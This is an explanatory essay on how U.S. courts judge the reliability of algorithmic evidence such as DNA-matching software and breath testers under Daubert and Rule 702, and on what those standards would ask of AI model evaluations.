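# How courts judge the reliability of algorithmic evidence, and what the same standards would ask of AI evaluations

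## How a court decides whether to hear technical evidence

Algorithmic evidence is the output of a computer program that a party offers in a legal proceeding to prove a fact. The best-known kind in American criminal trials comes from probabilistic genotyping, software that computes how strongly a mixed DNA sample supports the claim that a given person contributed to it. For about twenty years, judges have had to decide when such output is reliable enough for a jury to hear. AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, raise the same question. Examples include benchmarks (fixed sets of scored problems), red-team exercises (in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior), agent tasks and studies of human users.

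U.S. federal courts decide whether to hear technical evidence by applying Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, and three Supreme Court decisions from the 1990s that shaped the rule.

### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence, which is a question of admissibility. Lawyers call this role gatekeeping. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury decides how much to believe it, which is a question of weight. The party offering the evidence, called the proponent, has to persuade the judge to admit it. If the opponent loses that argument, it can still challenge the evidence in front of the jury through cross-examination and its own experts.

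A judge can admit expert evidence without finding that the expert is right. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the DNA-matching program TrueAllele was "reliable enough" for federal trials and that any remaining flaws were a matter for cross-examination.

A ruling on admissibility can end a case before it reaches a jury. In 2023 a federal trial judge in New York excluded all five experts who were prepared to testify that taking Tylenol during pregnancy can cause autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Without the experts, the plaintiffs could not show causation, and she entered judgment against them in roughly 550 lawsuits, according to the Second Circuit's decision in the appeal, *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026).

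Appeals courts review these decisions only for abuse of discretion, so they should leave a ruling alone unless it is plainly wrong, even if they would have ruled the other way. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite results on similar evidence, and both rulings can be upheld. This makes an appeals court's decision to uphold the admission of a method weaker support for the method than it looks.

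### From Frye to Rule 702

The older American test dates from 1923. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted the jury to hear the result of an early lie detector that tracked his blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States*, the appeals court ruled it inadmissible because the technique had not yet gained general acceptance in its field. The test left the decision to the relevant scientists, since a judge had only to find out what they thought.

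*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* replaced the *Frye* test in the federal courts in 1993. Two children born with limb defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, and the lower courts had excluded their experts because their methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could not be the sole test under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975. Judges now had to make sure that expert testimony rests on a reliable foundation and is relevant to the dispute. The Court offered five considerations to help them, now known as the Daubert factors: whether the theory or technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it gives a wrong answer, whether standards control how people carry it out, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it.

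No factor is compulsory. Bove called them "just guideposts", and some courts use a longer list. In *Alicia A. Cohen v. Ronald A. Cohen*, Judge Matey (2025) set out eight factors for the Third Circuit, adding the method's relationship to techniques already shown to be reliable, the witness's qualifications, and the method's uses outside court. Outside use could help the party offering an AI evaluation, since developers also run evaluations to decide whether a model is fit for release.

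In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to examine an expert's method, not the conclusions. It qualified that instruction in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals in the electrical transformers he had worked on. His experts relied in part on studies of infant mice that developed tumors after being injected with massive doses. The Court found too great an "analytical gap" between such studies and an opinion about Joiner's illness, and held that a judge need not accept a link between data and conclusion merely because the expert asserts it. *Joiner* also set abuse of discretion as the standard for reviewing these rulings on appeal.

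In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended *Daubert*'s gatekeeping requirement to all expert testimony, including testimony based on technical knowledge or experience. The expert in the case was a tire analyst who had examined a blown tire by sight and touch and blamed a defect. His side argued that *Daubert* covered only science. The Court asked experts to bring to court the same intellectual rigor that specialists in their field use in their ordinary work. An AI engineer's testimony about an evaluation would be subject to the same requirement, even if the engineer called evaluation a craft rather than a science.

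Rulemakers then wrote the substance of these cases into Rule 702 itself, in 2000, and tightened the wording in 2023. A qualified expert may now testify if the proponent shows the judge that four things are more likely than not true:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on enough facts or data;
- (c) the principles and methods behind it are reliable;
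- (d) the opinion stays within what those methods, reliably applied to this case, can support.

The 2023 amendment, in force since December 1 of that year, wrote the existing more-likely-than-not burden into the rule's text. According to a client note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the advisory committee that drafted the amendment had found that many judges were not applying this burden. They treated whether an expert had enough data, and how the expert had applied the method, as questions of weight for the jury. The committee's official note called such rulings an incorrect application of the rules.

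States set their own standards for admitting technical evidence. Most have moved toward *Daubert*, but New York, Pennsylvania and several others still apply a form of *Frye*. A state court may therefore ask whether software is generally accepted, while a federal court in the same city applies the full Rule 702 inquiry to the same software.

### How strict the gate should be

Judges still disagree about the issue that prompted the amendment. Lee Ann Sommerville sued Union Carbide and Covestro over exposure to ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, and sought medical monitoring for herself and others. Her expert used an air model to estimate exposure. The trial judge excluded his opinions because of doubts about the facts behind them, and in August 2025 the Fourth Circuit reversed. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the majority thought the judge had gone too far in examining those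 facts, which affected the opinions' weight and credibility rather than whether they were admissible. Chief Judge Diaz dissented, writing that a "modeling expert's methodology doesn't end with selecting a modeling system" and that the expert also has to develop the inputs and assumptions.

The companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They said the First and Fourth Circuits always leave attacks on an expert's factual basis to the jury, while the Fifth, Sixth, Eighth, Ninth and Federal Circuits do so only after the judge has found the basis sufficient. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that regularly urges courts to exclude expert evidence, filed a brief supporting them. It traced the Fourth Circuit's rule to a handful of decisions from the 1970s and 1980s, before *Daubert*, and said the courts that first issued those decisions had since abandoned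 them. Sommerville's lawyers replied that "there is no fissure" between the circuits, Mealey's reported in *Woman* (2026). The justices denied the petition on May 26, 2026, with Justice Alito taking no part (docket for *Union Carbide Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Lee Ann Sommerville*, 2026). The denial does not decide which side was right, and the Fourth Circuit's ruling stands in its five states.

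The Foundation has the stronger argument on the text. Rule 702(b) requires a proponent to show "to the court" that testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, which is inconsistent with a flat rule that factual objections always go to the jury. But under the committee's note, a judge need not exclude either side's expert when the experts disagree because they start from contested facts. The parties often disagree about whether an input is disputed or simply inadequate.

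*Cohen* is an example of strict gatekeeping. A woman sued her father for childhood sexual abuse that she said she had forgotten and later remembered, and each side had a memory expert. The trial judge spent less than half an hour of a single hearing on the two experts and decided to put them "on the same level", so that if one could say repressed memories were not real, the other could say that sometimes they were. The jury awarded $1.5 million. The Third Circuit threw out the judgment because a judge must examine each expert even when the other side has one too. Matey then examined the studies behind the testimony of the daughter's expert, who had said that recovered memories are as accurate as continuous ones. In one study, 12 of 75 women had gone through a period of not remembering abuse for which medical staff had examined them as children. The other study had 17 participants. The court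 found too great a gap, in *Joiner*'s sense, between these studies and the expert's opinion. It applied the version of the rule in force at the time of trial, before the 2023 amendment, so strict gatekeeping did not depend on the new wording.

*Rutledge*, decided on July 13, 2026, favors admitting more expert testimony, though it goes less far than its critics fear. The Second Circuit restored three of the five Tylenol experts. It focused mainly on Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist and dean of Harvard's school of public health, who had used the Bradford Hill criteria, a standard set of considerations for judging whether a statistical association is causal. The trial judge faulted him for analyzing autism and ADHD together, but the appeals court answered that epidemiologists often group outcomes this way, and that the Food and Drug Administration and Johnson & Johnson's own scientists had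 done something similar when they reviewed the same drug. The judge also faulted him for finding a link between dose and effect when no study had recorded actual doses. The appeals court answered that researchers in the field use days of use as a stand-in for dose, and that the judge had cited no scientific authority for demanding more. It added that preferring one study to another for a coherent scientific reason is not cherry-picking.

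The court still excluded two experts. It excluded Robert Cabrera because he had named the Bradford Hill factors without properly weighing them against each other, and Stan Louie because he had put the threshold of risk at 28 days of use during pregnancy without explaining how he got that figure from the studies he cited.

Most criticism of the opinion focused on one sentence, in which Judge Calabresi described the gatekeeper's role as shielding juries from testimony "outside the boundaries of ordinary scientific discourse", which he equated with "junk science". David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, objected in Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026) that Rule 702 does not set so low a bar for admitting testimony, and that much unreliable testimony is not nearly bad enough to count as junk. He also thought the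 court had relied on cases that predate the amendments and had in practice decided the question afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge.

His reading of the sentence is fair but incomplete as an account of what the court did. Nobody called Louie's work junk science, yet his testimony was excluded because he did not explain his threshold, which is ordinary *Joiner* reasoning. In a footnote, the court also endorsed a "middle-ground" in which judges take a hard look at how an expert applied an accepted method without deciding whether the expert is correct. It conceded that this is "easier said than done". Plaintiffs' lawyers will still quote the junk-science line, and trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont will have to decide how much weight to give it. Tylenol's maker, Kenvue, and several retailers asked the Second Circuit to reconsider, arguing that it had improperly restricted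 the trial court's gatekeeping, according to Law360's *Tylenol Maker Seeks 2nd Circ. Relook In Autism, ADHD Suits*. The court had refused by mid-October 2026, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*.

The case law reflects a disagreement about whether jurors or judges cope worse with difficult science. The Washington Legal Foundation cited research suggesting that cross-examination does little to change how jurors rate an expert, and that jurors assume admitted testimony has already passed some test of reliability. If so, jurors will give evidence more weight because a judge admitted it, even if the judge did so without scrutiny and left it "for the jury to weigh". In *Rutledge*, the concern was instead about a judge with no scientific training overruling specialists on what their own criteria mean. Judges admit that they struggle with the limits of their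 role. Lowenstein Sandler quotes Judge Adalberto Jordan of the Eleventh Circuit, who at a recent argument called the boundary between gatekeeper and decision-maker "unintelligible".

The circuits also do not divide neatly into strict and lax. The petitioners in *Sommerville* counted the Federal Circuit among the strict courts. But in April 2026, business groups asked the full court to rehear a case and reinforce the judge's duty to check an expert's methods, and it declined in June, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page for *Barry v. DePuy Synthes Companies* (2026).

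This difference could decide the outcome for an AI evaluation. Suppose the testers gave a model one attempt at each task and no software tools, and an expert concludes that the model lacks some dangerous skill. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, an objection to such limited testing might well go to the jury. A judge who follows the 2023 note would first have to ask whether the tests supply enough data for the conclusion. Under *Rutledge*, much would depend on whether evaluators work this way outside litigation, which may be hard to establish because practices in the field change from year to year. These applications to AI are inferences from cases about air models and painkillers.

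### What "reliable" means in law and in statistics

Statisticians use the word "reliable" more narrowly than lawyers do. To them, a measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A program that marks every correct answer as wrong is consistent but not valid. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) applies both terms to AI systems offered in court, and says judges should consider both. It defines validity as how accurately a system measures, classifies or predicts what it was designed to, and reliability as how consistently it does so under the same or similar circumstances.

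In law, "reliability" covers a method's consistency, its accuracy and how well it is applied to the case. In a footnote to *Daubert*, the Supreme Court noted that scientists distinguish reliability from validity, and said that for scientific evidence, legal reliability depends on validity. Rule 702 also addresses application, because an expert can take a method that is consistent and accurate in general and apply it badly to the facts. So if a technical report describes a benchmark as reliable because repeated runs gave nearly the same score, it has met only a small part of what a judge means by the term. Similar scores don't show whether the benchmark measures the quality its name suggests, which researchers call construct validity, or whether it bears on the lawsuit.

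### What an AI evaluation consists of, and how one reaches a court

A reported result such as "the model completed 12 of 200 hacking tasks" has five parts, and an opponent can question each of them. The first is the model version. Developers often update models and add filters and instructions, so the system the testers examined may not be the one a customer used. The second is the set of tasks, which someone chose or wrote to represent a larger activity. The third is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do. With better tools or more attempts, the same model might complete 40 tasks. The fourth is the grader, which decides what counts as success and may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. The fifth is the score, here 6 percent, which depends on the rule for counting partial successes and repeated attempts.

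The claim that a party wants to prove is separate from each of these parts. A party might use a fact about a test, such as "six percent of these tasks," to support the opinion that "this model could not have helped the man who attacked the hospital's network." *Joiner* would apply to the gap between that fact and that opinion.

An AI evaluation also differs from most algorithmic evidence because the AI model is the thing being examined. DNA software is an instrument that helps a court learn about something else, such as a sample found on a gun. In an evaluation, the instrument is the combination of tasks, elicitation and grader. If the grader is also an AI model, a court may have to assess whether one program is trustworthy in order to learn about another.

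Rule 702 applies most directly when an expert presents the evaluation or bases an opinion on it. A plaintiff can also quote a company's published test results against the company, under the separate rules for a party's own statements. A developer may have to file results with a regulator, and a court may see them if someone challenges the regulator's decision. Proposed Federal Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

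As of early December 2026, no ruling has surfaced in which a court applied Rule 702 to a safety evaluation of a general-purpose AI model. One may exist, since trial judges settle many evidence disputes orally or in unpublished orders. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues found few published opinions, if any, that dealt with the admissibility of AI evidence in depth. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the federal judges' manual on scientific evidence, still described the case law on AI as "limited". It added that even when precedents accumulate, courts will have to examine each system and its use on the facts, because systems differ in their data and methods and keep changing. For now, Rule 702's requirements for an AI evaluation have to be inferred from rulings on other technical evidence, the closest of which concern software that analyzes DNA.

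## What DNA-matching software computes, and the case that tests it

Probabilistic genotyping software computes a likelihood ratio from a laboratory's measurements of a DNA sample. The ratio compares how probable those measurements are under two hypotheses, usually that the suspect contributed to the sample and that an unknown person did instead. A person can calculate the ratio by hand for a clean sample, but most disputes in court are about samples that are not clean.

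### From a swab to a chart of peaks

A forensic DNA test examines roughly two dozen places in the genome, each called a locus. At each locus, a short stretch of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) gives the example of a locus on chromosome 7 where the letters GATA repeat between 5 and 16 times. Analysts call each variant an allele and name it by its number of repeats. Someone who inherited 10 repeats from one parent and 15 from the other has the genotype 10,15 at that locus.

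The laboratory copies the DNA at these loci millions of times and sorts the copies by length. On the resulting chart, each allele appears as a peak, and a taller peak generally means more DNA. One person's DNA gives one or two peaks at each locus, which an analyst can compare with a suspect's by eye. Three peaks at a locus mean at least two people contributed, but the chart does not show which peaks came from the same person. In a 2024 review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared the problem to separating several fingerprints left on top of one another.

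Mixtures became common as the tests became more sensitive. In the 1990s a laboratory needed thousands of cells, such as those in a visible bloodstain. Now it can work from a few skin cells left on a gun or a door handle, which other people have probably touched too. With so little DNA, the copying step is erratic. An allele that a contributor has may produce no visible peak, which analysts call drop-out. The copying can also slip and add a small false peak, called stutter, usually one repeat away from a true allele. Stray DNA can also add a false peak, called drop-in.

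These errors make manual reading unreliable because the analyst has to make a yes-or-no decision about every peak. A small peak at 13 beside a tall one at 14 may be stutter, or it may be the only trace of a third person. If the suspect has alleles 14 and 16 but the chart shows no 16, a strict analyst excludes him. A lenient one attributes the missing peak to drop-out, but the same reasoning could include many innocent people. According to NIST, studies over two decades have found that laboratories can reach a wide range of results from the same mixture.

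### One locus by hand

Suppose a sample from a victim's clothing shows alleles 10, 12 and 14 at one locus. The victim has alleles 10 and 12, and the suspect has 12 and 14. In the population, alleles 10 and 14 each have a frequency of 0.1, and allele 12 has a frequency of 0.2. Assume that exactly two unrelated people contributed, that the victim was one of them, and that the chart has no missing or false peaks.

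If the suspect was the other contributor, the chart had to show 10, 12 and 14, so the probability of this result is 1.

If the other contributor was an unknown person, that person must have supplied the 14, because the victim does not have it, and cannot have any allele that is absent from the chart. Three genotypes fit both conditions. The calculation doubles the probability of a genotype with two different alleles because either parent could have passed on either allele.

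| Unknown person's genotype | Probability | Expected peak heights at 10, 12 and 14, if both people left equal amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 14,14 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1 : 1 : 2 |
| 10,14 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 2 : 1 : 1 |
| 12,14 | 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 1 : 2 : 1 |

The total is 0.07, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.07, or about 14. The chart is about 14 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did.

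That is weak evidence, but a test covers many loci. If they are statistically independent, their ratios multiply, and ten loci like this one give about 350 billion. Errors multiply too, so overstating the ratio by 20 percent at each of the ten loci would make the final figure about six times too large.

### What TrueAllele and STRmix add

The hand calculation ignores the heights of the peaks, and it gives a ratio of zero if the chart lacks even one of the suspect's alleles. The two programs that dominate the American market, TrueAllele and STRmix, address both problems. TrueAllele belongs to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company founded by Mark Perlin. Two government-funded laboratories, in Australia and New Zealand, began developing STRmix in 2010, and John Buckleton is the senior member of its team.

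The last column of the table shows why heights matter. If the peaks stand at 1:2:1, only the genotype 12,14 fits well. An unknown person then has to match the suspect exactly, which has a probability of 0.04, and the ratio rises from 14 to 25. Over ten loci, the same list of alleles that gave 350 billion now gives about 95 trillion. Heights can also help the suspect. If they fit 14,14 a hundred times better than either other genotype, the ratio drops to about 0.94, which very slightly favors the unknown person.

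With several contributors, two dozen loci and possible drop-out at each, there are far too many combinations to list, so the programs sample them with a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The software starts with a guess about the contributors' genotypes, how much DNA each person left and how badly it has degraded. It works out what chart that guess would produce and compares it with the real one. Then it changes the guess slightly at random, keeping changes that improve the fit and some that worsen it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Combinations that fit the chart well come up often, and the software weights each combination by how often it comes up. It then combines the weights with the allele frequencies to compute the ratio. Because the search is random, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers.

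STRmix needs values, such as the usual size of stutter peaks, that a laboratory works out beforehand from its own data. According to the trial judge's opinion in *United States v. Anderson* (Brann, 2023), Perlin testified that TrueAllele needs no such calibration because it estimates these values from the evidence itself, which can take a day instead of five minutes.

### The choices left to the analyst

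Someone still has to decide how many people contributed. Suppose the analyst in the worked example assumes three people instead of two. The prosecution's hypothesis is now the victim, the suspect and one unknown person, and the defense's is the victim and two unknown people. Under the prosecution's hypothesis, both of the unknown person's alleles must come from 10, 12 and 14, which has a probability of 0.4², or 0.16. Under the defense's, the unknown people's four alleles must all come from those three and include at least one 14, which has a probability of 0.4⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 0.0175. The ratio is now about 9 at one locus and about 4 billion over ten, roughly a ninetieth of the earlier ten-locus figure.

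TrueAllele's analysts also set parameters for degradation and decide how many times to run the program, as Bove noted in *Anderson*. In STRmix, the height below which a peak counts as noise can greatly affect the result. Results also depend on the population the unknown person is assumed to come from. A Cybergenetics report for a New York case used the FBI's allele frequencies and a 1 percent allowance for shared ancestry. It gave two analyses of one item, the first assuming three unknown contributors and the second assuming four.

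NIST concluded that experts assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that for any given sample "there is no single, true likelihood ratio". Some ratios are still better than others, and laboratories can test a program's performance on mixtures of DNA from known people. But the figure is hard to assess without the assumptions behind it. An AI evaluation's score similarly depends on elicitation and on the grader, so a court might ask the party offering the score to disclose those choices too. This is an inference from the DNA cases, not something a court has held.

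### Why the ratio is not the probability of guilt

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses. Jurors want to know how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, which also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

If 1,000 people, including the suspect, were equally likely to have left the DNA, the odds on the suspect would start at 1 to 999. The single locus with a ratio of 14 would raise them to about 14 to 999, a probability of 1.4 percent. A ratio in the trillions would outweigh any realistic starting odds, provided that the model and its inputs are sound. But prosecutors also use small ratios. Cybergenetics' *New York v Edward Holley* describes a New York prosecution in which TrueAllele gave ratios of 53.3 for a cell phone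 and 23.8 for a car seat cover, and the judge admitted both in 2025 without a hearing. If the suspect were one of 100 equally likely contributors, a ratio of 53.3 would mean about a 35 percent probability that the suspect left the DNA.

Careful writers confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In their appendix, Siems and colleagues describe the numerator of the likelihood ratio as the probability that the evidence "comes from the suspect", when it is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed DNA. The Kings County Supreme Court, a trial court in Brooklyn, made the same mistake when it wrote that an analyst could call a mixture so many times "more (or less) likely" to be from a named person and two unknown people than from three unknown people. That wording compares the probabilities of the two hypotheses.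 The analyst should say that the laboratory's measurements are so many times more (or less) likely if the named person and two unknown people contributed than if three unknown people did.

The Third Circuit made a different mistake in *Anderson*. Bove wrote that a "positive likelihood ratio" supports the hypothesis that the target's DNA is present. The ratio has to exceed 1 to do that. A ratio of 0.001 is also positive, but it favors the other hypothesis by a thousand to one. The court's phrase would be correct for the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive only when the ratio is above 1. The mistake made no difference in *Anderson*, where the ratio was 11.5 trillion, but it could mislead a judge who relies on the opinion when the ratio is close to 1.

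The software addresses only whose DNA is in a sample. Even a certain answer would not show how the DNA got there, because people shed DNA constantly and can carry someone else's from one surface to another.

### United States v. Anderson

On October 31, 2019, police in Centre County, Pennsylvania, found a .40 caliber handgun in a bag that also held two loaded magazines and Hunter Anderson's ID. Anderson was on parole. Prosecutors alleged that he had fired at someone during a domestic dispute at a house three weeks earlier, and the state police laboratory matched a bullet from a wall of the house to the gun. A federal grand jury charged him with possessing a firearm as a felon, so the main question was whether the gun was his.

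The laboratory swabbed the gun and found DNA from several people, but could not say with scientific certainty whether any of it was Anderson's. Law enforcement sent the data to Cybergenetics, which ran TrueAllele on it five times, treating it as a four-person mixture, according to Perlin's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* (Forensic Magazine, 2026). The program calculated that the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more likely if Anderson had contributed than if another Caucasian had.

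Cybergenetics also put the data through five programs it had not written. Perlin lists their ratios as 1,710, 2,300, 111 million, 2.56 trillion and 17.2 trillion. Bove called each of them "similar" to TrueAllele's. They are similar in that all five exceed 1, but the highest is about ten billion times the lowest. Much of the gap is probably because some programs make fuller use of peak heights and so get more information from the same chart. The comparison is good support for the claim that Anderson's DNA was on the gun, but much weaker support for the figure of 11.5 trillion.

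Anderson asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. Brann heard Perlin testify for the government on December 21, 2022, and heard two defense experts on January 26, 2023: Nathaniel Adams, who has published on forensic DNA software, and Jeanna Matthews, a computer science professor at Clarkson University. Both said that TrueAllele did not qualify as reliable under established software engineering principles. Brann denied the motion that April. Anderson pleaded guilty on terms that let him appeal the ruling, and was sentenced to 78 months in prison.

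The Third Circuit affirmed on March 26, 2026. It held that the government's showing on all five Daubert factors favored admission, and it rejected Anderson's demand for the program's source code. Because of the plea, there was no trial, so no jury heard the 11.5 trillion figure and the defense never got the cross-examination the court had pointed to.

### People v. Hillary

Two programs gave different results on the same evidence in a New York murder case. Someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in his home in Potsdam on October 24, 2011. Prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with the family. The state police laboratory tested dozens of samples and excluded Hillary from every one that allowed a comparison, except scrapings from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, where it could neither include nor exclude him.

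The laboratory turned to Cybergenetics in 2013, whose TrueAllele software gave an inconclusive result. After Hillary's indictment in 2014, prosecutors had Buckleton analyze the same laboratory's data with STRmix. According to STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, the program gave a ratio of 526,000, or 335,000 after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The boy's DNA outweighed the other contributor's by about 100 to 1, so the evidence of the other contributor consisted of very small peaks.

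The rival companies disagree about the reason for the difference. STRmix's developer says that at the state laboratory's own cutoff of 50 units of peak height, the chart showed eleven alleles matching Hillary's and none unexplained. Cybergenetics says that STRmix excluded Hillary at 30 units and at most other cutoffs, so the two programs did not conflict. If Cybergenetics is right, the choice of cutoff determined whether the software's result counted for or against him. No neutral party appears to have resolved this disagreement.

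The judge excluded the STRmix result on other grounds. Catena (2016), in *The People of the State of New York -against- Oral Nicholas Hillary*, accepted that scientists in the field generally regarded STRmix as reliable, which satisfied New York's *Frye* test. But the program has six settings specific to each laboratory, and the state police had never validated it on their own samples. Buckleton took values for the settings from other sources he considered reliable. He entered zero for the rate of drop-in, although a higher figure would have helped Hillary. He conceded that this was only the "next best practice" and said he was relying on the program to tolerate slight inaccuracies.

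Catena also excluded a figure of 39 million, which Buckleton had computed with an older method that estimates how rarely a random person would match. The figure was about 74 times the STRmix ratio. Buckleton testified that the method could not lower the figure to account for Hillary's alleles that were missing from the sample.

Catena acquitted Hillary on September 28, 2016, according to Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016).

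*Hillary* and *Anderson* are hard to reconcile on whether a police laboratory must validate software that an outside organization runs on its data. In *Hillary*, Catena excluded the STRmix result because the police laboratory had not validated the program. In *Anderson*, Brann thought the same omission immaterial because the Pennsylvania police had not operated TrueAllele, and he looked instead at Cybergenetics' own validation. The best way to reconcile the rulings is to note that STRmix depends on settings from the laboratory that produced the data, while TrueAllele, if Perlin is right, does not.

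### How often courts have admitted the software

Courts have usually admitted this evidence, but most of the published counts come from the companies that sell it. Perlin testified that courts had admitted TrueAllele in 37 American cases, a figure that Bove repeated as uncontradicted. In *Appellate Decisions* (2026), Cybergenetics claimed more than fifty admissions in seventeen states and five federal districts by March 2026, and favorable rulings in all nine appeals. Its running list, *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, named 55 American trial-court cases in November 2026, of which 53 were favorable. In the other two, from Louisiana and Maryland, the judges did not use the evidence. For STRmix, Siems and colleagues found a count on Buckleton's own blog of at least 17 North American admissibility hearings.

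The TrueAllele list leaves out *New Jersey v. Pickett*, a 2021 appeal that Cybergenetics's side lost. The court ordered the company to give the defense its source code under a protective order. The omission is defensible because the court was not ruling on whether to admit the evidence.

Other programs and laboratories have done worse in court. In 2015 the Kings County Supreme Court excluded results from FST, a tool built by New York City's medical examiner, because DNA scientists did not generally accept its procedures. In a Texas murder case, a judge rejected STRmix results because the analyst had not followed the laboratory's procedures, according to STRmix's *Information regarding DNA results in the Haruka Weiser murder case (Texas)*. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found harmful error in a STRmix case where the trial judge had not held a Daubert hearing. A tally of rulings on a program can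 miss such cases. *Hillary* could count as a win for STRmix because Catena found the program generally accepted, even though its result could not be used at trial.

Many of the favorable rulings also rely on earlier ones. Siems and colleagues mapped the citations between them and traced many TrueAllele decisions back to one Pennsylvania appeal, *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). Some judges cited earlier rulings that admitted the software's output as proof that scientists accepted it. The *Pickett* court called this chain of rulings a "house of cards". Fifty rulings that rest partly on the first few are weaker evidence than fifty independent reviews of the studies would be, though some judges, including Brann, did hold full hearings.

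Some judges now see no need for a *Frye* hearing. In a New York case, a defendant argued in August 2025 that scientists do not accept STRmix for DNA mixtures that may come from five or more people, but Judge Gopee denied his request for a hearing.

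## Testing a program from outside, or reading its source code

Courts consider a method testable if someone could run a test that would show it to be wrong. Testability is the first Daubert factor, and it is easy to satisfy. In *Anderson*, Bove asked whether an opponent could challenge the method "in some objective sense" or would have to take the expert's word for it. Following an earlier Third Circuit case about fingerprints, he held that a method can satisfy this factor even if nobody has run a specific test of it.

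DNA-matching software easily meets this standard, because a laboratory can run it on mixtures of DNA from known people. The program has made a mistake if its ratio points away from someone who contributed DNA, or toward someone who did not. Engineers call this black-box testing, because the tester chooses the inputs and checks the outputs without seeing how the program produces them.

Reading a program's source code, its human-readable text, allows a different check. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists who advised the White House, distinguished between whether DNA software uses a scientifically valid method and whether it carries out that method correctly. Courts disagree about whether a defendant who can run the program may also read the code to answer the second question. The dispute began with breath tests for drunk driving. Judges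 in those cases ordered disclosure, so there is a record of what the reviewers found.

### Breath-testing machines

Twenty drivers charged in Middlesex County, New Jersey, challenged the Alcotest 7110, which estimates blood alcohol from breath. It measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. A retired judge heard four months of testimony and found the machine reliable in February 2007. Its manufacturer, Draeger, then joined the case, and the state supreme court sent it back so that the drivers' experts could examine the code.

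The review found one error that could produce a wrong result, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun* (2008). If the first two breaths give readings that are too far apart, the machine requires a third and then has six readings to compare, but the programmer had set aside memory for only four. The program could therefore lose the fuel-cell reading from the second breath, and if that was the lowest of the six, it reported the next lowest instead.

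Suppose the offense begins at 0.08 and a driver gives three breaths, with readings of 0.095 and 0.096, 0.081 and 0.079, and 0.082 and 0.081 (the infrared reading is listed first in each pair). The last two breaths agree closely, so the machine should take their lowest reading, 0.079, cut it to two decimal places, and report 0.07, which is under the limit. With the error, the machine reports 0.08.

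The printout still showed all six readings correctly. The court ordered prosecutors to recalculate the result in every pending case with three breaths, using a formula that Draeger's programmer had supplied. It thought perhaps 5 percent of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. But the state had doubled the permitted difference between the first two breaths' readings, which made third breaths rarer and hid the error.

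Draeger's own expert found this error. The two independent experts who read the code missed another feature. Fuel cells read low as they age, and the program compensated by raising the fuel-cell figure by up to a quarter of the difference between it and the infrared figure. The court learned of this only when Draeger's programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The drivers asked what else might be hidden in the code. The court answered with black-box evidence. The machine gave correct readings for solutions of known strength, and the fuel-cell figure was sometimes the higher of the two, which would not happen if the program were always raising it toward the infrared figure.

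The drivers' expert said he had found thousands of programming errors. The court attributed almost all of them to programming style. But it required the machine to print its software version on every report and the state to give detailed public notice of future changes.

In Minnesota, a dispute over a similar machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, lasted six years. The state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that drivers could get the source code only if they showed that it would help their defense. MPR News' *Court allows challenge to breathalyzer's reliability* (2009) reported that the court granted the code to Timothy Brunner, who had offered evidence of this, and denied it to Dale Underdahl, who had not. Trial judges later granted requests for the code in more than 4,200 cases, and the supreme court assigned the whole dispute to one judge.

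The code filled more than 1,100 printed pages. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012), the company the drivers hired to review it concluded that the machine gave valid alcohol readings and worked as designed. Other defense experts complained that the program had few self-tests and could not detect interference from cell phones, but the trial judge saw no good evidence that either problem had changed a reading.

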